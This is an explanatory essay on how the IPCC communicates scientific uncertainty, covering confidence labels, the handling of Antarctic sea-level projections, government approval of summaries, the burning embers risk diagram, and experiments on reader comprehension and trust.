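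Readers can have trouble telling what a confidence level applies to. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a March 2014 article, cites a sentence from that month's IPCC report on climate impacts. The sentence begins with scientists' uncertainty about how much warming would trigger tipping points, moves to the rising risk of crossing several of them as temperatures increase, and ends with "(medium confidence)". The label could apply to the whole sentence or only to the rise in risk.

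The statistician David Spiegelhalter and the journalism researcher James Painter both told Future Earth they supported having two scales. Painter gave the example that policymakers who hear only that a disaster is improbable may stop worrying, but might take notice if they also heard that scientists had high confidence in how severe its effects would be.

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 qualifiers in the 2013 report on the physical science, 1,979 of them for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood phrases were "likely" or "unlikely". They found the tone remarkably conservative given the overwhelming agreement among scientists that humans are changing the climate.

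Counting confidence labels makes the report look less certain than it is, for reasons that Herrando-Pérez and colleagues themselves describe. The firmest findings have no label, and one firm conclusion can rest on many uncertain ones. For example, the summary states as fact that the combined drivers of climate change are warming the planet, then rates ten of the drivers individually, four at high or very high confidence and six at medium or low. The count therefore includes the six weaker ratings but not the fact they help to support. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues propose a top category for established facts and want the IPCC to show how its headline conclusions depend on the smaller ones.

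### How the sea-level caveat travelled

Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. If warming destroys the shelves, the ice could flow into the ocean much faster, but scientists can't reliably estimate how likely that is. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how successive IPCC reports handled this uncertainty and how regional planners interpreted the wording. Several of the team helped write the IPCC's 2021 sea-level chapter, so the paper partly describes their own solution.

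| IPCC report | Judgment on rapid loss of ice |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Unlikely within the next century |
| 1995 | Likelihood of a major rise by 2100 "considered low", although lack of knowledge limits any estimate |
| 2001 | Very unlikely during the 21st century |
| 2007 | Likelihood cannot be assessed |
| 2013 | Could add up to several tenths of a metre by 2100 (medium confidence) |
| 2019 | Could push the rise above the likely range (low confidence) |
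| 2021 | Could add more than a metre by 2100 under high emissions; likelihood cannot be quantified |

In its first three reports, the IPCC treated what it could not quantify as improbable and left it out of its projection tables. By 2007 researchers had observed changes in the ice that existing models could not explain. The IPCC concluded that year that nobody could tell whether the flow of ice would speed up, slow down or stay the same. It gave no best estimate or likely range for sea-level rise, and instead printed the spread of the model results, which was 0.26 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s for the highest emissions. It also calculated that faster ice flow might contribute up to 0.17 metres, which would have raised the top of the range to 0.76 metres, but did not add this to the total.

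A figure caption in the chapter stressed that the authors could not assess the likelihood of any of the ice scenarios. In the table that governments saw in the summary for policymakers, the only warning was a column header describing the numbers as a model-based range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flows". A sentence in the accompanying text added that larger values were possible. Anyone who copied the numbers into another document could easily omit both the header and the sentence.

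Some observers thought the IPCC was brave to refuse to give a likely range that the science could not support. Others objected that including some ice processes but not others would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues suspect, but do not show, that some users planned on the incomplete range alone. Skilled readers handled the omission better. For example, a 2009 British assessment added the extra ice contribution to the IPCC's figures, compared the result with its own extreme scenario, and recommended using such scenarios for contingency plans and for deciding what to monitor.

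The 2013 chapter went back to giving likely ranges and included a caveat about Antarctica in its text, its main table and the summary's table. If parts of the Antarctic ice sheet began to collapse, the sea could rise above the likely range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. The range covered the middle 90% of the model results, but the chapter labelled it "likely" rather than "very likely" to allow for weaknesses in the models, which meant there was roughly a one-third chance of an outcome outside it. A footnote to the summary's table explained this choice.

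Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these numbers without an IPCC author on the team. Four teams interpreted the likely range as having a 90% probability, and one used the official definition of 66–100%. None interpreted it as "about 66%", as the IPCC authors intended. Four of the five teams considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason. The teams apparently knew about the danger from other sources, so missing the caveat did less harm than misreading the range.

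Misreading the range could be expensive. Suppose a port would suffer $300 million of damage if the sea rose past the top of the range. If a third of the probability lies outside the range, half of it above, the chance of that damage is about 17% and the expected loss is $50 million. A planner who mistakenly gives the range a 90% probability would put the chance at 5% and the expected loss at $15 million. That planner would see raising the port's wall for $30 million as a waste, although it is worthwhile on the intended reading.

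Local planners rarely use a full set of projections. California's 2017 assessment included a table of several percentiles and an extreme scenario with no assigned probability, based on a federal estimate that the sea could plausibly rise by at most 2.5 metres by 2100. In their guidance the next year, state officials drew boxes around certain columns of that table. Projects that could tolerate some risk were to use the 83rd percentile, and those with the most to lose were to use the extreme scenario. Experts in Maryland put their better-supported projections in the main table and the higher ones, from a model of collapsing ice cliffs, in the text below. An early draft had both in tables, but the team worried that readers would miss the difference in confidence.

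In its 2021 report, the IPCC took the opposite risk and put the doubtful numbers in the main figures and tables. It combined several probability distributions, each from a different way of modelling the ice, without favouring any of them. Suppose one method puts the 17th and 83rd percentiles at 0.5 and 0.9 metres, and another puts them at 0.6 and 1.1. The combined range runs from 0.5 to 1.1, and under either method there is at least a 66% chance of an outcome inside it. The more the methods' results differ, the wider the combined range.

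The IPCC gave two ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The methods in which it had medium confidence gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres. Adding an ice-cliff model and a structured survey of ice experts, in which it had low confidence, raised the upper end to 1.60 metres, and the IPCC attached no likelihood to this wider range. The summary for policymakers shows this upper end through the century as a dashed line above the shaded likely ranges.

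Baylor Fox-Kemper, who led the writing of the 2021 chapter, explained the purpose in a Brown University interview, *Q&A* (2023). He said that if scientists project a metre of sea-level rise, and possibly up to a metre more, and a town builds a 1.25-metre wall, people will be very upset if the water rises by two metres. He also warned that a town that spends heavily or moves people for a disaster that never comes wastes money and loses trust in the scientists.

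The dashed line's weakness is its label, "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". The IPCC defines a low-likelihood outcome as one whose probability is low or not well known, and Kopp and colleagues stress that the second meaning matters here. Most people will read the label as "improbable", which is the mistake the IPCC made until 2001. The low-confidence projections also cover only a low and a very high emissions path. Current policies point to emissions between the two, so many planners have no low-confidence figure for the future they are most likely to face. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the new format leads regional assessment teams to read the range correctly and plan for outcomes above it.

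### Line-by-line approval

Governments control the summary for policymakers, where the 2007 caveat was reduced to a header, more closely than any other part of a report. Experts and governments comment on several drafts, and government delegates then meet the scientists and approve the summary sentence by sentence. The chapters behind it get much less scrutiny. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by De Pryck and Hulme, describes the approval session for the 2021 science report, held online from 26 July to 6 August.

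Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to a draft sentence that called human influence on the warming of the climate system unequivocal. As a compromise, the sentence named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead. India's delegate replied that the strength of the evidence varied among the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and her fellow authors agreed. Saudi Arabia accepted it after a small edit, and "unequivocal" stayed. Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference.

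Critics charge that this procedure makes the reports too cautious. According to *Uncertainty*, delegates sometimes question qualifiers just to slow the meeting down. Authors expect this, so they decide beforehand which findings are worth defending and leave some contentious ones in the chapters and out of the draft. The session record does not show this caution because delegates never discuss the omitted findings.

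The qualifier counts give the charge little support. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues scored confidence from 1 to 5, and the 2013 summary averaged 3.3, while the other parts of the report, which governments did not approve line by line, averaged between 3.1 and 3.5. Governments could still have lowered the summary's confidence, since authors tend to pick their firmer findings for it, which should have raised its average. But Herrando-Pérez and colleagues put more of the blame on fear of public attack than on the delegates. The IPCC had good reason to be afraid after its 2007 report wrongly called it "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035, a date that was off by centuries.

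Defenders reply that approval commits governments to the findings, because a delegation that has accepted every sentence can't easily dispute the science when it negotiates over emissions. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The IPCC describes its assessments as a key input into international climate negotiations, but that shows only that negotiators use them.

The argument over the next set of reports is better evidence that governments take approved text seriously, since they would be unlikely to argue for so long over the date of a document they felt free to ignore. For nearly three years they have failed to agree on when to publish the reports. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, explains that some want all three in 2028, in time for the next global review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want a slower schedule that runs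 into 2029.

The same dispute shows how requiring everyone's consent can delay decisions. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without one. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reported that in early December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) warned that countries may have to settle the next phase of climate action without an agreed scientific view on critical questions, including how far some of the warming can be reversed.

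## The burning embers diagram and tests of IPCC figures

Government delegates approve the figures in an IPCC summary for policymakers as well as the text. They approved the burning embers diagram, the IPCC's best-known picture of climate risk, in 2001 but not in 2007. The diagram is a row of bars that shade from white through yellow and red to purple as risk rises with global temperature. Experts decide where the colours change, and most of the argument about the diagram has been over whether governments should accept a picture based on judgment. Researchers have paid much less attention to how readers interpret it.

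### The five reasons for concern

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate, meaning interference by humans, but they did not define "dangerous". To help them decide what counts as dangerous, a chapter of the IPCC's 2001 report sorted the risks into five broad categories, called the reasons for concern, which the IPCC has kept with small changes since. The descriptions below draw on the IPCC's *Figure FAQ16.5.1*, a simplified version of the diagram from the 2022 report on impacts.

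| Reason for concern | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Ecosystems and ways of life confined to a narrow range of climates, such as coral reefs, mountain glaciers and the Arctic and its Indigenous people |
| Extreme weather events | Harm to people, property and nature from heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfire and coastal flooding |
| Distribution of impacts | Harm that falls much harder on some groups or regions than on others |
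| Global aggregate impacts | Worldwide totals, such as economic damage or species lost |
| Large-scale singular events | Abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet |

The categories overlap, so five red bars are not five independent warnings. A cyclone that ruins a poor coastal district, for example, counts as an extreme event, an unevenly distributed harm and part of the worldwide total of damage.

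### From studies to colours

To make an ember, authors first decide what the bar covers, including which harms count and how much adaptation to assume. According to the notes that the IPCC (2025) published with the diagram's data, the main bars assume little or no adaptation, meaning scattered, local adjustments to what people already do. The authors then gather studies of damage that has already happened and projections of damage at higher temperatures.

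Next they place up to three transitions on the bar, using fixed definitions of the risk levels. Risk is undetectable (white) as long as researchers cannot detect any impact and attribute it to climate change. It becomes moderate (yellow) once they can do so with at least medium confidence. High risk (red) means severe and widespread impacts. Very high risk (purple) means that severe impacts may be irreversible, or the hazard persistent, and that people have limited ways to adapt. Observations can largely determine where white turns yellow, but the change from red to purple depends on projections and on which impacts the authors judge severe.

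The IPCC's 2022 chapter on the reasons for concern used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing estimates from specialists, to place the transitions. Typically, each specialist gives an estimate privately, sees the others' estimates and reasons, and may then revise. Suppose six specialists estimate the warming at which the risk to threatened systems becomes very high, and their answers are 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0 °C. The bar would shade from red to purple between 1.2 and 2.0 °C, with the midpoint at the median, 1.5 °C.

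These answers are invented, but the result matches the top of a real bar. In its 2022 summary for policymakers, the IPCC's best estimate is that the risk to unique and threatened systems changes from high to very high at 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 1.2 to 2.0 °C, and it has high confidence in that placement. This means that if people adapt little, these systems are already at high risk by 1.2 °C of warming, and the risk climbs to very high by 2 °C. For extreme weather events, the best estimate for the same change is 2.0 °C, with a range of 1.8 to 2.5 °C (medium confidence).

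Putting the two bars side by side helps a government compare the Paris Agreement's temperature goals of 1.5 °C and well below 2 °C. At 1.5 °C, threatened systems are about halfway to very high risk, while extreme weather is still at high risk. At 2 °C, threatened systems have reached very high risk and extreme weather is about halfway there. The comparison works because all the bars share a temperature axis. An AI version of the diagram would need a substitute for that axis.

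The diagram is easy to misread in three ways. Probability is only one of the considerations behind a risk level, so purple does not mean "very likely". The confidence rating applies to the position of the transition, not to the harm itself. The blended colour is also ambiguous, because six specialists who all thought the risk grows steadily from 1.2 to 2.0 °C would produce the same shading as six who expected a sudden jump but disagreed about the temperature at which it would happen. Smithson criticised probability ranges for the same ambiguity.

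### Choosing the colours in 2001

For a doctoral thesis, the geographer Mahony interviewed 13 scientists who had worked on the diagram between 1999 and 2009. One influence on them was a "traffic light" that climate researchers had published around 1990. It turned from green to amber at 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and to red at 2 °C. Its designers urged governments to aim for green and avoid red.

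A draft of the embers also ran from green to red. The team dropped the green because many people took it to mean "no risk", which the team did not intend. They replaced it with white, although the chapter defined white in much the same way, as no risk or a virtually neutral one. The team also tried some blue at the bottom of the bar for worldwide economic impacts, because an economist on the team had found that slight warming would bring net gains. They removed it because other studies found losses from the start of warming. As a result, the finished bar did not show that economists disagreed.

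The authors had little evidence for placing the colours. One pointed to areas of the printed diagram where they had few or no data points. Another said they blurred the boundaries on purpose, so that nobody would conclude that 1.9 degrees was good and 2.1 degrees bad. They ordered the bars largely for looks, so that the yellow would rise diagonally across the page.

An economist on the team recalled that the final version had "a bit more red" than they had agreed on. By then everyone was exhausted from arguing, and they assumed nobody would take the diagram seriously. Other authors described the colour placement as extremely conservative. These recollections date from about ten years later, and they conflict. An outsider could hardly have settled the matter in 2001 either, because the finished diagram shows very little about how its authors reached their judgments, as Mahony and Hulme (2012)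 point out in *The Colour of Risk*.

### How the blur became a number

In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea, who later led the writing of the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider noted the temperature at which each of the diagram's five bars turned red. They used these temperatures as points on a probability curve for the onset of dangerous climate change, which they called a consensus estimate. They used it to calculate that climate policy could reduce the probability of dangerous change from about 45% to nearly zero.

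They later explained that as warming crossed each threshold, more people would regard it as dangerous. That is a reasonable way to think about danger, but the five temperatures marked five kinds of harm rather than five estimates of the same thing. The 45% also depended on where a small group had put the red, and that group had deliberately blurred the boundaries so that no one could read off exact temperatures.

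The axis could also mislead readers. The 2001 diagram measured warming from 1990, when the world was already about 0.6 °C warmer than before industrialisation, but the European Union's 2 °C target used a pre-industrial baseline. The target therefore belonged at 1.4 °C on the diagram. Greenpeace in Australia invited readers to run a finger along the 3-degree line to see where current policy was leading. That line represented about 3.6 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, so anyone using the EU target's baseline would have looked too far up the bars and seen too much red.

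### The 2007 dispute

For the 2007 report, the chapter's authors at first updated the reasons for concern only in words. A small group of American authors later decided over dinner to redraw the diagram too. By then it was too late to add the new version to the chapter, so they proposed it for the summary for policymakers, which governments were to approve in Brussels that April.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) records that, in a side group, Switzerland called the diagram too vague, while Italy supported it because policymakers already knew it from the previous report. The United States asked for time to consider it and suggested putting it in the later synthesis report instead. Spain replied that the two documents had different readers. The next day, the delegates agreed to leave the diagram out.

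Schneider, a coordinating lead author of the chapter, said the main opposition came from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. He complained that these governments, all heavily dependent on fossil fuels, had accepted the text but refused the figure as "too much of a judgment". He argued that their logic was faulty because the 2001 diagram had also been a judgment and the new figure only updated it. Many delegates from Europe, Canada, New Zealand and the small island states wanted to keep the figure, since a colourful chart has more force than a written description.

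The opponents had a good procedural case. The summary is supposed to condense the chapters, and this diagram was not in any of them, so reviewers had not had the chance to check it. There was also a substantive case, because a coloured bar has to change colour at some temperature and readers cannot see why it changes there, whereas a sentence can explain the reasoning or leave the temperature vague. Some scientists from other countries agreed that the orange gradients were too subjective.

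The supporters had the stronger argument about the use of judgment in general. IPCC authors use judgment in every confidence rating, and the convention's question of what counts as dangerous cannot be answered without it. Leaving out the diagram made the judgments harder to see but did not remove them from the report, because the written version still contained them.

Schneider blamed the governments' economic interests. Mahony thinks this is too simple and points to different national ideas of objectivity. In comments on the 2001 draft, an American reviewer called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and insufficient to inform policy. A German reviewer worried instead that the diagram would suggest serious harm began only at 2 or 3 °C, even though coral was already bleaching and glaciers were already shrinking. Mahony connects the American comments with a political culture of trusting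 numbers and requiring proof of harm before regulating, and the German ones with a tradition of precaution.

The comments are consistent with both that explanation and Schneider's. Germany had helped to establish the EU's 2 °C target, so its reviewer had a policy to defend, as the American reviewer may have had. A few comments by unnamed reviewers are not enough to tell whether culture or policy interests shaped them. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* argued instead that findings are more credible for having survived scrutiny by governments that would rather do nothing. That is a fair point about the findings that stay in a summary, but readers can't tell whether governments blocked a missing finding or scientists never made it.

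### Making the judgments traceable

Joel Smith, Schneider and colleagues then submitted the diagram to *Nature* and *Science*, where reviewers objected to its subjectivity, as oil producers had, and asked for clearer support for each decision. The diagram finally appeared in another journal in 2009, in *Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the IPCC*, which concluded that smaller temperature rises than the 2001 report had estimated would have significant or substantial consequences. In the new version, the red reached further down the bars.

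The IPCC brought the diagram back in its 2014 report, with purple as a new top level and explicit criteria for every colour. Moderate risk now required impacts that researchers had detected and attributed to climate change, whereas the 2001 version was based on a general sense of when harm began. The 2014 report also added confidence ratings for the transitions. According to Marbaix (2024), the IPCC has gradually extended the format from the original five categories to more specific risks.

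*Burning embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), a review in a *Nature* journal, compared the diagrams across reports. The risk assigned to a given temperature has generally risen with each new assessment. Only two of the five bars reached very high risk in 2014, but all five did in 2022, at temperatures between 1.2 and 4.5 °C.

Zommers and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating evidence. That probably explains most of it, since researchers have observed a great deal of damage since 2001. But the definitions, authors and method also changed between reports, and any of these can change where a colour appears. The finished diagrams don't show how much each factor contributed. Mahony and Hulme similarly point out that the spreading red in the 2009 version shows a change in scientists' judgment, not in the danger itself.

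Zommers and colleagues therefore want an explicit, transparent and systematic elicitation for every ember. If authors recorded the studies they used, each expert's first and final estimates, and the reasons for any change, a later team could repeat the exercise and explain why its answer differed. The record would also show whether a wide transition reflects a risk that rises gradually or disagreement among the experts. Elicitation of this kind would not make the diagram objective in the sense the American reviewers wanted, because someone still has to decide what counts as severe.

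### Colour and the temperature targets

Mahony and Hulme examine how the diagram's colours affect readers before they take in any numbers. Red has stood for heat on scientific charts since the nineteenth century, and in Western culture it has meant danger for far longer. They compare the diagram to an expressionist painting, which aims to convey a feeling about its subject more than its appearance. In their view, the diagram works well as a rough guide to the temperatures at which danger might begin, but less well as a representation, because a reader cannot trace a patch of colour back to the studies behind it. It also gives a single global picture, although the same warming affects a Pacific atoll and central Europe very differently.

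Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, found that people have used the diagram to argue both for and against a global threshold beyond which climate change becomes dangerous. The bars can support either argument because their colours change, which suggests a threshold, but the changes are blurred.

Others think the diagram has strengthened the idea of a threshold. *Threshold, budget and deadline* says the reasons for concern and the embers played a critical role, although the IPCC has never explicitly named 1.5 or 2 °C as the limit. According to *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management*, the diagram informed both targets. It can only have reinforced the 2 °C target, because the traffic light already had its red line there around 1990 and the EU adopted the target in 1996, five years before the embers appeared. The diagram may have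 had more influence on the 1.5 °C target, which governments adopted later, but these accounts don't show what negotiators learned from it.

### Tests of other figures

The burning embers diagram has been in use for more than 20 years, but there is little direct evidence that readers, including policymakers, understand it as intended. *Visuals* (2022), a review of research on the IPCC's figures, covers the diagram's history and the debates about its method, but reports no experiment that tested how readers interpret it. The other sources on the diagram discussed here don't describe one either.

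Researchers have tested other IPCC figures. *Visuals* describes a study in which people similar to the IPCC's intended readers looked at a chart of projected temperatures from the 2007 report. The uncertainty in the chart had two sources: how the climate responds to emissions, and how much people will emit. Most participants attributed nearly all of it to the climate models and largely overlooked emissions, the part that governments can control.

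The clearest evidence about officials comes from Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (2020), in *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*. They emailed 1,036 people found through participant lists for the UN climate conferences and the websites of environmental protection agencies. The 110 who completed the survey came from 54 countries, and 67 of them worked for governments or intergovernmental bodies and 43 for other climate-related organisations. They also recruited 33 junior diplomats from the German foreign office for comparison.

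Every participant saw two graphs from the health chapter of the 2014 report, with their captions, and answered a multiple-choice question about each with the graph still in view. In one graph, larger areas meant greater harm to health. The other showed how many years would pass in future between very hot days of a kind that used to come once in 20 years, so a shorter bar meant more frequent heat. Participants had to pick which of four regions would have such days most often. The correct answer was Central America and Mexico, which had the shortest bar.

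| | Climate officials and staff (110) | Junior diplomats (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, graph where bigger means worse | 76% | 85% |
| Correct, graph where taller means rarer heat | 41% | 46% |

Of the 143 participants, 59 (41%) chose northern Europe, which had the tallest bar but would have such heat least often. About as many answered correctly. Fischer and colleagues overstate this result when they write in their abstract that the majority drew the opposite conclusion. A majority did answer incorrectly, and roughly seven in ten of those chose northern Europe. Only about a third would have done so if they had been guessing among the three wrong answers.

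The 24 staff of environmental protection agencies also had to say where the heat would be least frequent. Those who had chosen northern Europe for the most frequent heat tended to choose Central America and Mexico, so they were consistently reading the graph in reverse.

Participants also rated how certain they were, from 25% ("just guessing") to 100%. With the easier graph, officials who felt surer were somewhat more likely to be right. With the harder graph, certainty was unrelated to accuracy. Among those who said they were completely certain, about 80% were right about the easier graph, but only half were right about the harder one. Misplaced certainty is the practical danger, because an official who feels certain has no reason to check the caption or ask a scientist. Those who felt more certain also tended to be more satisfied with the graphs.

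People misjudged which region would suffer most. They did not come to think that heatwaves would become rarer worldwide, and their belief that extremes would increase hardly changed after they saw the graph. The mistake still matters to anyone dividing money for cooling centres between regions.

The experiment cannot show that the upside-down bars caused the whole gap of 35 percentage points, because the harder graph also had more data, an uneven scale and poor axis labels, and most participants got only one question per graph. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying one feature at a time. They also think officials in general would do worse than these volunteers, since people who answer such a survey are likely to be more interested in graphs and climate than those who don't.

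The graph could easily be redrawn so that taller bars mean more frequent hot days. If a hot day will come every 2 years in one region and every 10 years in another, the bars could show the number expected in 20 years, which is 10 and 2. The embers already follow this principle, because higher on the bar means hotter and redder means worse. The Fischer result therefore gives no reason to think that officials read the embers backwards. Officials probably have trouble with other things, such as the baseline, the assumption about adaptation and the meaning of the blur, but these remain untested.

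### Interviews about draft figures

van den Broek (2020), in *The perils of counter-intuitive design in IPCC graphics*, noted that the IPCC had since given its authors guidelines on good design, and expected better figures in the next reports. The IPCC also hired designers and tested some figures on users. But a 24-page style guide is only useful if authors apply it, and many did not.

For a study published in 2024, researchers showed 20 policymakers and practitioners from 12 countries three draft figures for the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting emissions. The interviews took place in March 2021. The IPCC's staff had picked these figures partly because they feared the figures were too complex. Half the interviewees used climate science very often in their work, and the rest used it less often. For each figure, they described the main message without seeing the caption, rated how easy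 the figure was to understand from 1 to 5, and then rated it again with the caption.

All three figures had a median rating of 3 without the caption, and two of them rose to 4 with it. The comments were more revealing than the scores, since some people who called a figure easy were also confused about it. Twelve of the 20 said they look at the figures before deciding what to read in a report, so a bad figure can lead people to skip the text.

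One figure showed emissions under various policies. Its error bars covered the middle half of the model results in most years but the middle 90% in 2030 and 2050, with no explanation in the figure. Fourteen people found the error bars confusing, though only two had noticed the inconsistency before they saw the caption. Readers who missed it would have concluded that the uncertainty suddenly grew in the two years that matter most for climate targets.

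Another figure rated how feasible it would be to change sectors such as energy and buildings, and used stars to show the level of confidence. Eleven people wanted an explanation of the stars. One frequent user of climate science doubted that they helped, since nearly everything had three or four. Readers thus had trouble with the confidence scale, as IPCC authors do, and they had only the stars to go on, with no definition nearby. In the third figure, on investment, 16 people could not tell what the inner and outer rings of a pie chart stood for, and eight complained about missing units.

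The researchers turned the comments into a one-page checklist for IPCC authors. Its main points are these:

| Problem in the drafts | Advice |
|---|---|
| Several messages competing in one figure | Choose one that matters to policymakers and remove what doesn't support it |
| Titles that only name the variables | Put the finding in the title |
| Unexplained symbols, axes and units | Label them in the figure, so that it makes sense without the caption |
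| Colours too alike to tell apart | Use clearly different ones |
| Jargon and abbreviations | Explain or avoid them |
| Captions that read like technical footnotes | State the message, then explain each part of the figure |

The researchers also advise authors to test drafts on the intended readers. They recruited their 20 volunteer interviewees through the networks of the IPCC and the UN Foundation, so a less friendly audience might have found more faults. Interviews on this scale can identify kinds of confusion but can't establish how common they are among policymakers.

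Cutting detail from a figure can mislead readers when the detail shows uncertainty. The error bars in the emissions figure confused people, but without them a reader would see a single line for each policy and might take it for a forecast. Using the same range throughout and labelling it would remove the confusion and keep the information. Putting the finding in the title also carries a risk, because someone has to choose which finding to use, and the title can be copied into a presentation without the rest of the figure.

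After hearing the results, the IPCC's authors simplified the emissions figure, the only one of the three that appears in the published summary. They cut the number of scenarios, moved the detail for the target years to a separate panel and stated the conclusion in the title. The title is 32 words long, has three abbreviations and describes warming above 1.5 °C as "likely" without printing the probability range beside the word. The researchers did not test the new version on policymakers.

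## Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Writers of assessments sometimes leave uncertainty out because it clutters a sentence or a chart. Many also fear that readers who learn how uncertain a finding is will discount both the finding and the people who produced it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons for this fear. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have warned that people dislike uncertainty and may attribute it to poor science. Johnson and Slovic found that people thought an agency more honest when it admitted uncertainty, but that this did not seem to make up for doubts about its competence. Osman and colleagues have argued that the drive for openness about uncertainty does more harm than good.

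In the debates over tobacco and climate change, some groups used scientific uncertainty to spread distrust and weaken support for regulation, as Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) point out in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. An official who has to defend a costly rule may therefore prefer a flat statement to one with caveats that opponents could quote.

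Readers can lose trust in a finding without losing trust in the people behind it. An assessment body can tolerate doubt about one weak finding, but if readers come to doubt the body itself, they will trust its strong findings less too. How much trust they lose also depends on whether they learn that a number has a range around it, that the evidence is of poor quality, or that experts disagree.

### A range around a number

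In an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers left in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales across all the topics.

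| | No uncertainty | Range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but barely lowered trust. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by some amount.

Researchers express such gaps as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the vague sentence by 0.55. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the range will trust the number less than a randomly chosen reader who saw no uncertainty 54 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. For the vague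 sentence, the figure is 65.

One explanation is that readers who learn only that a number is uncertain cannot tell that the error is about 5% either way, and imagine a larger one. But another of the experiments counts against this. The researchers halved and doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot" in the sentence, and neither change significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed. Readers apparently reacted more to the admission of uncertainty and its form than to the amount of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a precise range makes the admission look less like incompetence.

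Stating uncertainty in numbers can still lower trust. When a news-style article said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust. Adding "±99,000" instead did reduce it, as did giving the range without the 116,000. Calling the number "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because it did not make readers think the number was less certain.

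The researchers then ran a trial on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article reporting that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and 1,531 answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not change trust in the figure or the statisticians. This is good evidence that a range does little harm in real news. It is weaker evidence about vague wording, because the only verbal version tested was "estimated". Readers also rated the statisticians' trustworthiness highly, at about 5.3 out of 7.

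Later work mostly agrees. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that stating uncertainty in numbers made information seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source, while vague words damaged trust in the source. Reactions differ by country, though. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes parallel trials in Norway and the United States that gave people information on whether glasses protect against COVID-19. A margin of error combined with a plain-language statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the information in Norway, but the drop in the United States was much smaller and not statistically significant.

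### The quality of the evidence

A range usually covers only the error that statisticians can calculate. It leaves out biased samples, badly designed studies and missing data. Assessors describe these problems with labels, such as the IPCC's confidence levels or the "low", "moderate" and "high" quality ratings used in medicine.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested labels rating the quality of evidence on an infographic about COVID-19. The infographic gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. In their larger experiment, 1,191 Americans saw it with a label calling the evidence high quality, a label calling it low quality, or no label.

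| | "Low quality" | No label | "High quality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1–7) | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effect of eye protection (1–7) | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

The "low" label reduced trust by an effect size of 0.25 compared with no label, while the "high" label made no significant difference. Schneider and colleagues concluded that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were good, which goes a little beyond the data. The unlabelled group's average was about two-thirds of the way from the "low" group's to the "high" group's, so readers may instead have assumed the evidence was fairly good and reacted more strongly to the "low" label than to the "high" one. Either way, people believe a weak finding more when it has no label than when they know how weak it is.

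The labels affected what people planned to do less consistently. In an earlier experiment with 949 people, those who saw "low" said they were less likely to wear eye protection than those who saw "high", but the larger experiment found no significant difference. In the earlier experiment, people who were better with numbers reacted more strongly to the labels, which may matter for technical staff in ministries.

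### Disagreement among experts

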